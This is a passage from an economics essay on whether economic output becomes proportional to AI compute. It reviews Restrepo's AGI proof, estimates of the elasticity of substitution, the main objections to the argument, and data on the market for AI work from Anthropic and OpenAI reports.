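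He and colleagues also report that the company's monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold over the same months. If the extra spending caused the whole increase, the elasticity of pull requests with respect to spending was about 0.18 (ln 1.7 ÷ ln 20). Pull requests also became larger, and adjusting for their median length roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.36. The true elasticity could be higher still, because many developers were switching from another AI tool whose cost is missing from the data. Even so, an elasticity near 1 looks unlikely at this company over those months.

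### How well economists know σ

When a company first gets more AI, it still has the same staff, buildings and procedures, so σ is low. Over several years it can retrain people, build new facilities and automate more of the work, which makes substitution easier. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 holds the set of automated tasks fixed. They note that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher once firms can change which tasks they automate, so they treat estimates of that elasticity as upper bounds on σ. They cite a review with a mean estimate of 0.3 and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Nordhaus's estimates ran from 0.66 to 1.12.

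These estimates imply very different limits on output. With equal weights and a fixed X, the CES function caps output at 1.3 times its starting level if σ is 0.3, 2.8 times if σ is 0.6, and 512 times if σ is 0.9. At σ = 0.9, a tenfold rise in AI work would multiply output by 2.9, compared with 3.2 at σ = 1, so the cap would be hard to detect in early data. A σ below 1 therefore does not by itself mean that output will soon stop growing.

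Most of these estimates also come from data on ordinary machines and workers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between researchers and research compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as compute became cheaper relative to pay. Their simplest model gives σ = 2.58, which would let extra researchers largely make up for a shortage of compute.

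In their other model, Whitfill and Wu assume that larger AI models require larger experiments, so they count the experiments a company can run at close to full scale. That gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Both results rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, so the second result is especially doubtful.

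If experiments do limit AI research, more chips can relieve the shortage, because a company can use them to run both more AI researchers and more of the experiments those researchers need. But research on drugs or materials also needs laboratories, test subjects and time for reactions or side effects to appear, which more chips do not directly supply.

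## When output becomes proportional to compute

Scarce complements limit output only as long as compute cannot supply them. If AI could also run the laboratories, build the power plants and check the results, owners of compute could expand every input together. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses this idea to prove that output eventually becomes a constant multiple of compute. This proof is the strongest theoretical case for the AK assumption, and it rests on three premises.

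The first premise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Let r be the amount of compute that does as much of a given task as one person. If L people and k units of compute work on the task, the amount of work done is

X = L + k/r

Each task has its own r, which may be so large that automating the task would be wasteful. Restrepo includes physical tasks, since computers can control machines, and suggests treating compute for those tasks as a bundle of computation and energy. He also thinks enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. One of his examples is an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired.

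The second premise is that compute grows without bound, although it is finite at any given time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 FLOP per second and might reach 10^54 in the long run.

The third premise is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Work is the only input in the model, so land and raw materials never run short.

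### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount and the value of one more unit both stay bounded. Crafts, hospitality and customer support might be supplementary.

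Discussing the paper with Fradkin in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell suggests that tasks in a CES function are bottlenecks when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 or less. Restrepo's definition is broader. At σ = 2, output can grow without limit while one input stays fixed, but the value of another unit of that input also rises without limit, which makes it a bottleneck under his definition. The same holds at any finite σ.

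### The proof

1. Output grows without limit. Owners could divide their compute among all tasks in fixed proportions, and constant returns mean that twice as much compute would then produce twice as much. The best way of using compute must do at least as well.
2. Compute takes over part or all of every bottleneck. Suppose that only people did one of these tasks. Their number is fixed, so the value of one more unit of their work would have to rise without limit. The value of compute in its other uses does not rise as compute becomes more plentiful. Eventually r units of compute would produce more in the bottleneck than elsewhere, and owners would move them there.
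3. People's work can then be measured in compute. If every task is a bottleneck, compute now does some of each. A person who does a task saves the r units of compute that would otherwise do it. People add most by doing whichever of their tasks has the highest r. Adding up these savings for all workers gives H, the compute equivalent of human work.
4. The economy now behaves as if it had a single input, K + H. With constant returns, output is proportional to it:

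Y = A × (K + H)

A is the output of one unit of compute when owners divide compute among tasks in the best proportions. Since H is fixed, its share of the total shrinks towards zero as K grows, and output approaches AK.

Supplementary work adds only a bounded amount to output, so leaving it to people does not hold back growth. Suppose replacing the musicians at a concert would take 20 units of compute, but another concert is never worth more than what five units can produce elsewhere. Owners of compute would then leave concerts to people, however much compute they had.

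### A two-task example

An economy of 100 people produces solar power, which requires planning and installation. Output is √(planning × installation), so both tasks are bottlenecks. One unit of compute can replace a planner (r = 1), and four units can replace an installer (r = 4). Everyone can do either job.

| Compute, K | Who does what | Output | Output added by one more unit | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
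| 50 | Compute plans, people do both | 75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | Compute plans, people install | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | Compute plans, people install | 141 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 400 | Compute plans, people install | 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | Compute does both, people install | 350 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | Compute does both, people install | 2,600 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Up to 100 units, each added unit of compute frees a planner to work partly on installation. Between 100 and 400 units, everyone is already installing, so more compute produces more plans for the same number of installers, and returns diminish. Beyond 400 units, it becomes worthwhile to use compute for installation too. Human work is then equivalent to 4 × 100 = 400 units of compute, so output is 0.25 × (K + 400), where K is the amount of compute, and each added unit raises output by 0.25 however large K becomes.

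At 400 units, α is only 0.5 because people still account for half of output. It approaches 1 as compute grows relative to human work. Marginal output therefore becomes constant well before total output becomes proportional to compute.

How far marginal output falls before it levels off depends on how hard the second task is. If replacing an installer took 10,000 units of compute instead of four, marginal output would fall a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 0.005, and would not level off until the economy had a million units.

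Restrepo's result also gives no date for the limit. Fradkin doubts that such results reveal much about the first hundred years after AGI. Because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, he shows how output depends on compute, but not whether output can pay for more compute.

### Constant returns before full automation

The first rows of the table show that returns can also be constant while compute is scarce. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a general condition for this. In their model, machines can do a share Φ of tasks, only people can do the rest, and σ between tasks is below 1. One unit of capital, which includes compute, robots and factories, does as much work as one person. If capital per worker is no more than Φ/(1 − Φ), output is

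Y = A × (K + L)

Korinek and Suh say this region behaves like an AK model. Capital is so scarce there that people still do some tasks that machines could do, and each new machine lets a person move to other work. The threshold does not depend on σ, so returns can be constant even if tasks are strong complements.

If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, returns are constant up to nine units of capital per worker and diminish after that. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks, which puts the threshold at about 1.6 units. The simulated economy already has 4.6 units per worker, so its returns are diminishing. For returns to be constant with the same capital, machines would have to be able to do 82 percent of tasks.

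In one simulation, a burst of automation pushes the economy into the region, but capital catches up and the economy leaves it around year nine. Only full automation removes the threshold. In the simulations with full automation, the economy then grows by 18 percent a year.

### When compute also does research

Restrepo extends his model to an economy in which compute does scientific work as well as production. Output is then multiplied by the level of technology, Z. He assumes that ideas get harder to find, so that

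growth rate of Z ∝ research ÷ Z^β

with β above zero. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if Z^β grows as fast as research. Once AI does all kinds of research, and a fixed share of compute goes to it, research grows at the same rate as compute. Technology is then proportional to K^(1/β), and output to K^(1+1/β).

The output elasticity α is therefore 1 + 1/β, which is above 1. With β = 2, if compute grows 20 percent a year, technology grows 10 percent a year and output grows 30 percent. Growth is steady rather than explosive in Restrepo's model because he assumes compute grows at a fixed rate. If owners reinvested a constant share of output in chips, growth would accelerate, as in Epoch AI's example.

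Korinek and Suh analyse such reinvestment in a related model with σ = 1. In their model, output becomes infinite in finite time once automation has gone far enough in production and research together. They add that fixed resources would probably limit both production and research eventually.

Restrepo's extension requires AI to do every essential research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how far research capacity can grow if people still have to do some of them. When σ is below 1, research capacity has a ceiling even with unlimited compute. The formula for this ceiling is the same as in Jones and Tonetti's case in which displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At 90 percent automation and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times the capacity of human researchers alone.

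### Objections that change the timing

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews growth models of this kind and calls their predictions for output "radically assumption-sensitive". Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question each of Restrepo's premises in *Discussion*, a published response to him. Several of their objections affect when output becomes proportional to compute but do not rule it out.

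Some tasks may need enormous amounts of compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if automation costs halved every year. But as long as r is finite and compute keeps growing, its owners will eventually have enough for these tasks too.

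Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, makes a similar objection about physical work. Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects. Bara departs from Restrepo, he says, by giving cognitive and physical tasks different compute requirements, but Restrepo's r already varies between tasks.

In Bara's example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical. Compute starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and grows by about 22 percent a year. It takes about 11.5 years to match a billion hours of cognitive work and 92 years to match a billion hours of physical work. Between those two dates, the two kinds of work have equal weight and labour receives half of income, so α is about 0.5.

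The 92-year estimate depends on a doubtful starting point. Elsewhere Bara gives the world's AI capacity as 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second and would come to about 3 × 10^29 operations a year. But a billion hours is a year's work for only half a million people. With the higher capacity and a workforce a thousand times as large, matching physical work would take about 40 years at Bara's growth rate, or about seven at the 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips quoted earlier. These estimates all exclude the time needed to build robots.

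Slower progress in hardware could add to the delay. Thompson and colleagues report that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Chips that do many calculations in parallel have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate for a while. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too, after which more compute would cost proportionally more.

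Marginal output from compute could also fall so far before it levels off that compute stops growing. In the solar example with r = 10,000 for installation, marginal output has to fall by 99 percent before returns become constant. An economy that financed chips from their earnings might stop expanding long before that point and never reach constant returns. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which automation stays too expensive and compute never grows beyond a certain level.

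Output could also become proportional to compute sooner than Restrepo's definition of AGI suggests. Thompson and colleagues argue that AI only needs to do a set of tasks that is enough for output to keep growing, rather than all work. They describe an economy in which tasks are imperfect substitutes, but one more unit of any task adds only a limited amount of output, however scarce that task is. Every task is then supplementary, and output can grow without limit even if machines expand just one task.

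### Objections that defeat proportionality

If machines can never do some bottleneck task, r is infinite for that task and Restrepo's proof fails. Bara considers a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ is 1, in which an essential physical task with weight β always requires people. Labour then keeps a share β of income, and α stays at 1 − β however much compute there is. With σ below 1, output would approach a ceiling, as in the earlier CES examples.

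*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that the true bottleneck is the cost of having people verify AI's work. Verification would stop output from becoming proportional to compute only if machines could never do it. The software company that automated part of its code review within a year suggests that at least some verification has a finite r. Accepting legal liability may be different, because the law could require a person to do it however capable machines are.

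The result also would not hold if compute had a permanent limit, because Restrepo needs K to grow without bound. In the solar example, an economy whose compute stopped growing at 300 units would never reach the range of constant returns. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) treats energy supply and waste heat removal as fundamental limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that when thousands of chips work together, slow communication between them can leave much of their capacity unused. Communication matters less for separate copies of a model than for one very large computation.

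Scarce materials and land undermine the premise of constant returns. Thompson and colleagues give the example of rare earth minerals, which more work cannot readily create. Restrepo's result would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Restrepo acknowledges that finite resources can invalidate his argument about wages, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

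Even a minor fixed input prevents output from becoming proportional to compute. Korinek and Suh add one with a weight of 10 percent, so that with full automation

Y = A × (K + L)^0.9 × M^0.1

where M is the fixed input. Once capital far exceeds labour, α is about 0.9, and each tenfold increase in capital lowers output per unit by about a fifth. People in this model stop adding capital when its yearly return, before wear, falls to 14 percent. If the return started at 50 percent, capital could first grow about 340,000-fold. This assumes that other inputs can partly replace the fixed one. If nothing could replace it, growth would stop much sooner.

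### What people want as they grow richer

Restrepo's production function combines goods and services into one measure of output, so it also has to reflect what consumers want. Thompson and colleagues point out that constant returns may therefore fail even if factories can double everything they make. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If AI can provide these services, the shift in spending changes A, because each service needs a different amount of compute. Output can still become proportional to compute once the mix of spending stabilizes.

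Satiation is a more serious problem. If people stopped wanting more of anything, AI work could keep rising in proportion to compute while its value did not. Fradkin notes that people want only so many live performances, but satiation with one product only makes it supplementary, as long as people still want more of something else. Positional goods, which people value for how they rank against what others have, cause a similar problem, since compute cannot give everyone the best house in town.

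Fortune (2026) describes a scenario in which owners of capital already have all they want and displaced workers can't afford to buy anything, so demand collapses. The economist Alex Imas takes the risk of high unemployment seriously but thinks the economy probably wouldn't shrink. Owners who want nothing more for themselves could also keep spending their income on chips. Physical output might then continue to grow in proportion to compute without making anyone better off.

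People may also want some work because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what fans pay for. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the "relational sector", where the human element is part of a product's value, and expects demand to move towards it. Benzell mentions a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a member of a priestly family, though Fradkin replied that a virtual priest might collect the coins.

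In his conference slides, Restrepo answered that human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that work with mainly cultural value is unlikely to be a bottleneck. The answer depends on how spending changes as incomes rise. If people always spent 20 percent of their income on work only humans can do, α for total output would stay at 0.8. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model with sufficiently advanced automation, but those models may not capture a lasting taste for human work.

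Society can also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In one simulation, a government limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible in the long run. This lowers output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually produces a small fraction of what it could have without the limits.

Compute could keep financing its own growth even if people always want some work done by humans. Rebelo's condition for endless growth applies only to the goods that reproduce capital, and human services such as concerts and ceremonies are not used to make chips. Total output would then grow more slowly than compute, but the part of the economy that makes compute could still have constant returns. A shortage of a mineral that chips require, or a law requiring human approval of every new power plant, would affect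 that part directly.

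## Whether new abilities open valuable tasks faster than compute fills the old ones

As long as AI's abilities stay the same, owners of compute use it for the most valuable tasks first and each additional chip for less valuable ones. A new ability can interrupt this decline by making possible tasks worth more than those the last chip added was doing. The value of a unit of compute therefore depends on whether the range of valuable tasks grows faster than the amount of AI work.

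Suppose AI can do 250,000 tasks for which buyers would pay at least $20, 1 million for which they would pay at least $10, and 4 million for which they would pay at least $5. With enough compute for 1 million tasks, the price is $10 and revenue is $10 million. Four times as much compute lowers the price to $5 and raises revenue to $20 million. AI then becomes able to do a new kind of work that offers just as many tasks at every price. Buyers now have 8 million tasks worth at least $5 to them, but there is still only enough compute for 4 million, so the price rises to about $7 and revenue rises to about $28 million.

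The tasks that new abilities open are not always among the most valuable. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, had Claude Code update his five-year-old paper on voting by mail. Hall said that papers like this should be updated but "no one ever does that". The task was new for AI, but researchers had not thought it worth their time. Such a task raises the price of AI work only if it is worth more than the least valuable task that still gets compute.

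### Two paths to full automation

In Restrepo's proof, output eventually becomes proportional to compute. Restrepo also describes two extreme ways of getting there. In the first, AI can already do every task but compute is scarce, so owners automate the tasks that need the least compute first. The value of one more unit of compute then falls steadily towards a positive floor.

In the second, chips are plentiful and abilities are the limit, so AI takes over each task as soon as it learns how. The marginal value of compute can jump up when a task becomes feasible. Restrepo proves that more compute never raises its own marginal value while abilities stay fixed, so the value cannot rise between these jumps.

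The solar-power economy from the previous section illustrates both paths. It has 100 people. One unit of compute can replace a planner, and four units can replace an installer. The table shows how much output one more unit of compute adds.

| Compute, K | AI can plan and install | AI can only plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

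If AI learns to install when the economy has 10,000 units of compute, output rises from 1,000 to 2,600 and the marginal value of compute rises from 0.05 to 0.25. With only 300 units, learning to install changes nothing, because compute is still more useful for planning. A new ability therefore raises the value of compute only if compute is already abundant in the older tasks.

Installation is the last task in this economy, so the marginal value stays at 0.25 from then on. If many tasks were left to learn, the marginal value would start falling again after each jump. Restrepo thinks the real transition could combine the two paths. His model takes the date of each new ability as given, so it does not show whether abilities or compute will advance faster.

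### How fast the market has to grow

Let N be the size of the market that AI can serve, measured by how many tasks buyers would want at a price of $1. If new tasks have the same spread of values as old ones, the price of AI work is

P = (Q/N)^(−1/ε)

where Q = E × K is the amount of AI work and ε is the price elasticity of demand. The price stays constant if the market grows as fast as AI work. Revenue is

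R = N^(1/ε) × Q^(1−1/ε)

which is the earlier revenue formula with N in place of the constant c.

Suppose the number of chips and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, so that AI work grows ninefold. If ε is 2 and no new tasks appear, the price of AI work falls to a third and revenue triples. Revenue per chip then stays constant, even though AI has gained no new abilities and α for compute alone is only 0.5. Constant revenue per chip is therefore weak evidence for either new abilities or constant returns to compute.

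The general condition comes from dividing revenue by K:

R/K = N^(1/ε) × E^(1−1/ε) × K^(−1/ε)

If N, E and K grow by factors n, e and k in a year, revenue per chip is constant when

n = k ÷ e^(ε−1)

The table shows how much the market has to grow each year if the number of chips triples.

| | Efficiency triples | Efficiency rises 1.5-fold | Efficiency stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.6 | 4.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 3-fold |
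| ε = 1.2 | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 3-fold |
| ε = 2 | no growth | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| ε = 3 | can shrink by two thirds | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |

With ε = 1.2, the market has to grow 2.4-fold a year, or 81-fold over five years, even though efficiency triples each year. If efficiency stalls, the market has to triple every year whatever ε is, because only the extra chips add work. When ε is below 1, better algorithms reduce revenue, so the market has to grow even faster than the number of chips.

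Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025 suggest which row is most realistic. They estimate that inference output grew about 39-fold while its price fell 94 percent. Unless the market shrank, ε can't have been above about 1.3, because a stronger response to the lower price would have produced more than 39 times the output by itself. If ε was 1.2, the market grew about 1.4-fold, but it needed to almost double to keep spending per unit of compute constant. This calculation is rough, partly because they count some improvements in ability as more work rather than a larger market.

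More compute can also enlarge the market by training models with new abilities. If N is proportional to K^θ and efficiency is constant, the output elasticity for revenue is

α = 1 − (1 − θ)/ε

The AK assumption then requires θ = 1, so that doubling compute doubles the market. With θ = 0.5, α is 0.75 if ε is 2 and 0.58 if ε is 1.2. Data on how people use AI can suggest whether N is growing, but they don't give an estimate of θ because they can't separate growth due to extra compute from growth due to better ideas or more customers.

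### The wages attached to AI tasks

In this model, when ε is above 1, the average value of the tasks that buyers pay for is a fixed multiple of the price. With ε = 2, the average task is worth twice the price. If AI work grows faster than the market, the price falls and so does the average value of a task.

Anthropic (2026) reports on how people use its Claude models in a series called the Economic Index. It matches conversations to a government list of the tasks in each American occupation and values each task at the average hourly wage of the people who do it. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) gives the averages across editions, in February 2026 dollars. People chat with Claude on the Claude.ai website, and developers use the API to build Claude into their own software.

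| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | $49.30 | $48.90 | $48.30 | $47.90 |
| API | no data | $50.50 | $50.40 | $50.70 |

The average American wage was $37.30. The Claude.ai average fell by about 3 percent in 13 months, which Anthropic attributes mostly to an increase in simple questions, such as those about sports or the weather, and to coding moving to the API. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total between November and February. Nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49 percent.

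Over those three months, then, people mostly spread their use of Claude across tasks it could already do. But the wage measure is a poor guide to how fast value is falling. A question about tax law is valued at an accountant's wage even if the person asking would pay nothing for the answer. Since every occupation pays a wage, the average would barely move even if extra answers became almost worthless. The list also leaves out work that nobody did before AI. In an interview with Patel, Imas complained that the database behind it is rarely updated and of very low quality.

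OpenAI's data show a similar move towards everyday use. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt user report*, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025, so the ratio of non-work to work messages grew about 2.4-fold. People may have been running out of valuable uses, or ChatGPT may have been reaching new customers who had never used it for work. New customers enlarge the market even if they lower the average value of a task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Claude's most recent users also used it for lower-wage tasks.

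AI can also let people do existing tasks that belong to other occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. The share ranged from 28 to 77 percent across occupations, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*. A salesperson might use ChatGPT to analyse customer data instead of asking an analyst, or might do an analysis that nobody would otherwise have done. Both uses enlarge the market for AI, but only the second increases the total amount of analysis.

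### How quickly coding agents found paying users

Coding agents are the clearest case of a new ability that people soon paid to use. Until August 2025, the average OpenAI employee produced less than 10 percent of their tokens with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December, and that the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. By June, the average employee produced over 85 percent of their tokens with Codex.

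Codex use also spread quickly outside OpenAI, whose staff have unusually easy access to it. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times as many as in February. Knowledge workers who were not developers made up about 20 percent of users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

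Employers were paying for this work too. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek* cites data from Jellyfish, which makes analysis tools for software teams, showing that spending on coding agents rose tenfold between January and autumn 2026 and reached about 2 percent of engineering costs. It could grow another fiftyfold before it matched everything these companies spend on engineering. Another tenfold rise would take it to 20 percent of those costs, and employers would then probably expect it to replace other spending.

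The tasks seem to have become more valuable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27 percent. For sessions that built something new, it rose by 43 percent.

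This is better evidence of new abilities than the Claude.ai wages, since each kind of task rose in value and the mix of tasks also changed. But Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse, and it can't see whether anyone used the finished code. The estimates are also per session, so they don't show whether a unit of compute became more valuable.

More valuable work usually takes more compute. In the June edition of the Economic Index, conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those about work in the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn about 2.2 times as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The relationship is noisy, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many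 tokens.

Growth in token use is therefore also a poor measure of the market. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) notes that output tokens are not the same as completed work or economic value.

People's attention may limit how much agent work can expand. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If the agents wrote twice as much, reading it would take the whole week.

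Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents. Users elsewhere have also learned to direct several agents at once. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* reports that about half of Codex users now run multiple tasks at the same time on a given day, up from less than a third in mid-April. If people can safely check a smaller share of AI output, the same number of people can use much more of it.

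Much of the new demand comes from old problems that had been too expensive to solve. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026) summarises Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its business customers. Customers more often gained from handling more work or improving their service than from cutting costs. Of 100 internal programs they built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. Companies have a large backlog of such work, but it will eventually run out if they stop finding valuable additions to it.

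### Are longer tasks worth more per hour?

AI researchers often measure progress by how long a task would take a person. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 70.2 percent of Codex users had requested at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent had requested one that would take more than eight hours. A language model made these estimates, and users who requested one long task may usually request short ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median run stayed at about 45 seconds.

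At a constant wage, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much. The value per unit of compute stays the same if the task also takes twice as much compute, and falls if it takes more. On this view, longer tasks help keep compute from losing value only by adding to the work it can be used for.

The opposing view is that a complete project is worth more than the sum of its hours. One reason is that people need time to explain a task and check the result. Suppose this takes 20 minutes however long the task is, and the worker earns $60 an hour. Delegating a half-hour task saves 10 minutes, or $10. Delegating an eight-hour task saves 7 hours and 40 minutes, or $460. The second task is 16 times as long but saves 46 times as much.

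In this example, the saving per hour of delegated work rises from $20 to $57.50, but it cannot exceed the $60 wage. The gain is smaller if longer tasks take longer to check. A buyer may also value a complete project at more than the wages it replaces, for example because AI finishes in a day what would take a team a month. But if people are available to do the same work in time, competition keeps the price near their wages.

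Longer tasks also fail more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate fell as work became more complex, and therefore roughly halved its forecasts of productivity gains. Suppose an AI completes a one-hour task half the time. If a two-hour task consists of two such tasks that both have to succeed, the AI completes it a quarter of the time. The expected value is half an hour's wage in both cases, so if the longer task uses twice as much compute, it yields half as much value per unit of compute.

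The amount of work in longer tasks also matters. Suppose the economy has as many working hours in tasks of one to two minutes as in tasks of two to four minutes, four to eight, and so on. An AI that can do tasks of one to 32 minutes covers five of these ranges. Doubling the limit to 64 minutes adds a sixth, which enlarges the market by only 20 percent. For the market to grow 2.4-fold in a year, as required with ε = 1.2, the limit would have to double seven times, to about 68 hours. The following year would require about 17 more doublings. The market can therefore grow far more slowly than exponentially even when the length of tasks AI can do grows exponentially.

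In the earlier example, delegation could triple the value per hour. If it did so for every task, it would multiply N by 3^ε, or about 3.7 if ε is 1.2. That would provide about a year and a half of the required growth, but it could happen only once. Contrary to the calculation's assumption, people do not yet use AI for every task it can do, so wider adoption could also enlarge the market for some years even if AI's abilities stopped improving.

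### Growth through new products

If AI only took over work that people already do, total wages would limit the size of its market. Epoch AI compared American spending on computing hardware, about 0.6 percent of GDP, with wages, about 60 percent. Replacing all labour could therefore raise spending on compute about a hundredfold. If the number of chips tripled every year, that increase would keep revenue per chip constant for just over four years.

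Spending on compute would reach its limit sooner if automation were less complete. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models jobs as bundles of tasks, some of which AI automates and some of which it creates. In the most extreme scenario for 2030, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) reports, AI automates about half of all cognitive work. GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. Even if owners of compute received the entire share of income that labour lost, spending on compute would be only about 34 times what it would be in an economy without AI. If the number of chips tripled every year, it would grow 34-fold in just over three years. Anthropic's economists stress that the scenarios are not forecasts.

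Epoch AI suggests that saturated markets may explain why computers' share of the American economy has fallen since about 2000. People bought many smartphones when they were new, but a second phone is of little use. Epoch AI expects AI to follow the same pattern if it remains just a better chatbot. Once nearly everyone has a good chatbot, halving the compute it runs on would mainly reduce how much compute companies need. For spending to keep growing, AI has to open new areas of economic activity, and Epoch AI thinks automating labour is a large enough one.

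In the same interview with Patel, Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued that new products can keep demand growing after people have enough of the old ones. He imagined someone in medieval Mongolia who might predict that automation would give people all the yogurt, yurts and horse transport they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, richer societies invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects something similar with AI, though he says it could go either way.

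A simple model shows how many new products this takes. Suppose people divide an amount of AI work Q equally among m products, and the value of each product is proportional to the work that goes into it raised to the power 1 − 1/ε, with ε above 1. Total value is then

V = m × (Q/m)^(1−1/ε) = m^(1/ε) × Q^(1−1/ε)

This has the same form as the revenue formula, with the number of products in place of the size of the market. If ε is 2, a hundredfold increase in AI work raises value tenfold with no new products, about 32-fold with ten times as many products, and a hundredfold with a hundred times as many. Returns therefore stay constant only if the number of products grows as fast as AI work.

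Past growth in variety does not show that AI can add products at that speed. New products often need factories, tests and time for customers to learn what they are for. Imas also pointed out that economists lack data on how strongly consumers respond to prices, which they would need to tell whether demand for old products is running out.

New products also have to keep using compute. A drug that AI designs once and a chemical plant then makes could be extremely valuable but add little to demand for chips. An AI tutor that works with each pupil every day would need compute for as long as people used it.

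## How models of AI takeoff link compute to output

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI improves quickly and makes the economy grow several times faster than it does now. Models that estimate how fast this could happen need a rule for how much output an extra unit of compute produces. In some models, output is proportional to the machines that produce it. In others, returns diminish at first, and output becomes proportional only once AI can do every task. Forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue don't need such a rule because they don't include compute.

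### Models in which compute runs into a limit

Robin Hanson's 2001 model relies on falling hardware prices to keep growth going. By the rule derived earlier for compute whose price falls at rate h, output grows at

αh ÷ (1 − α)

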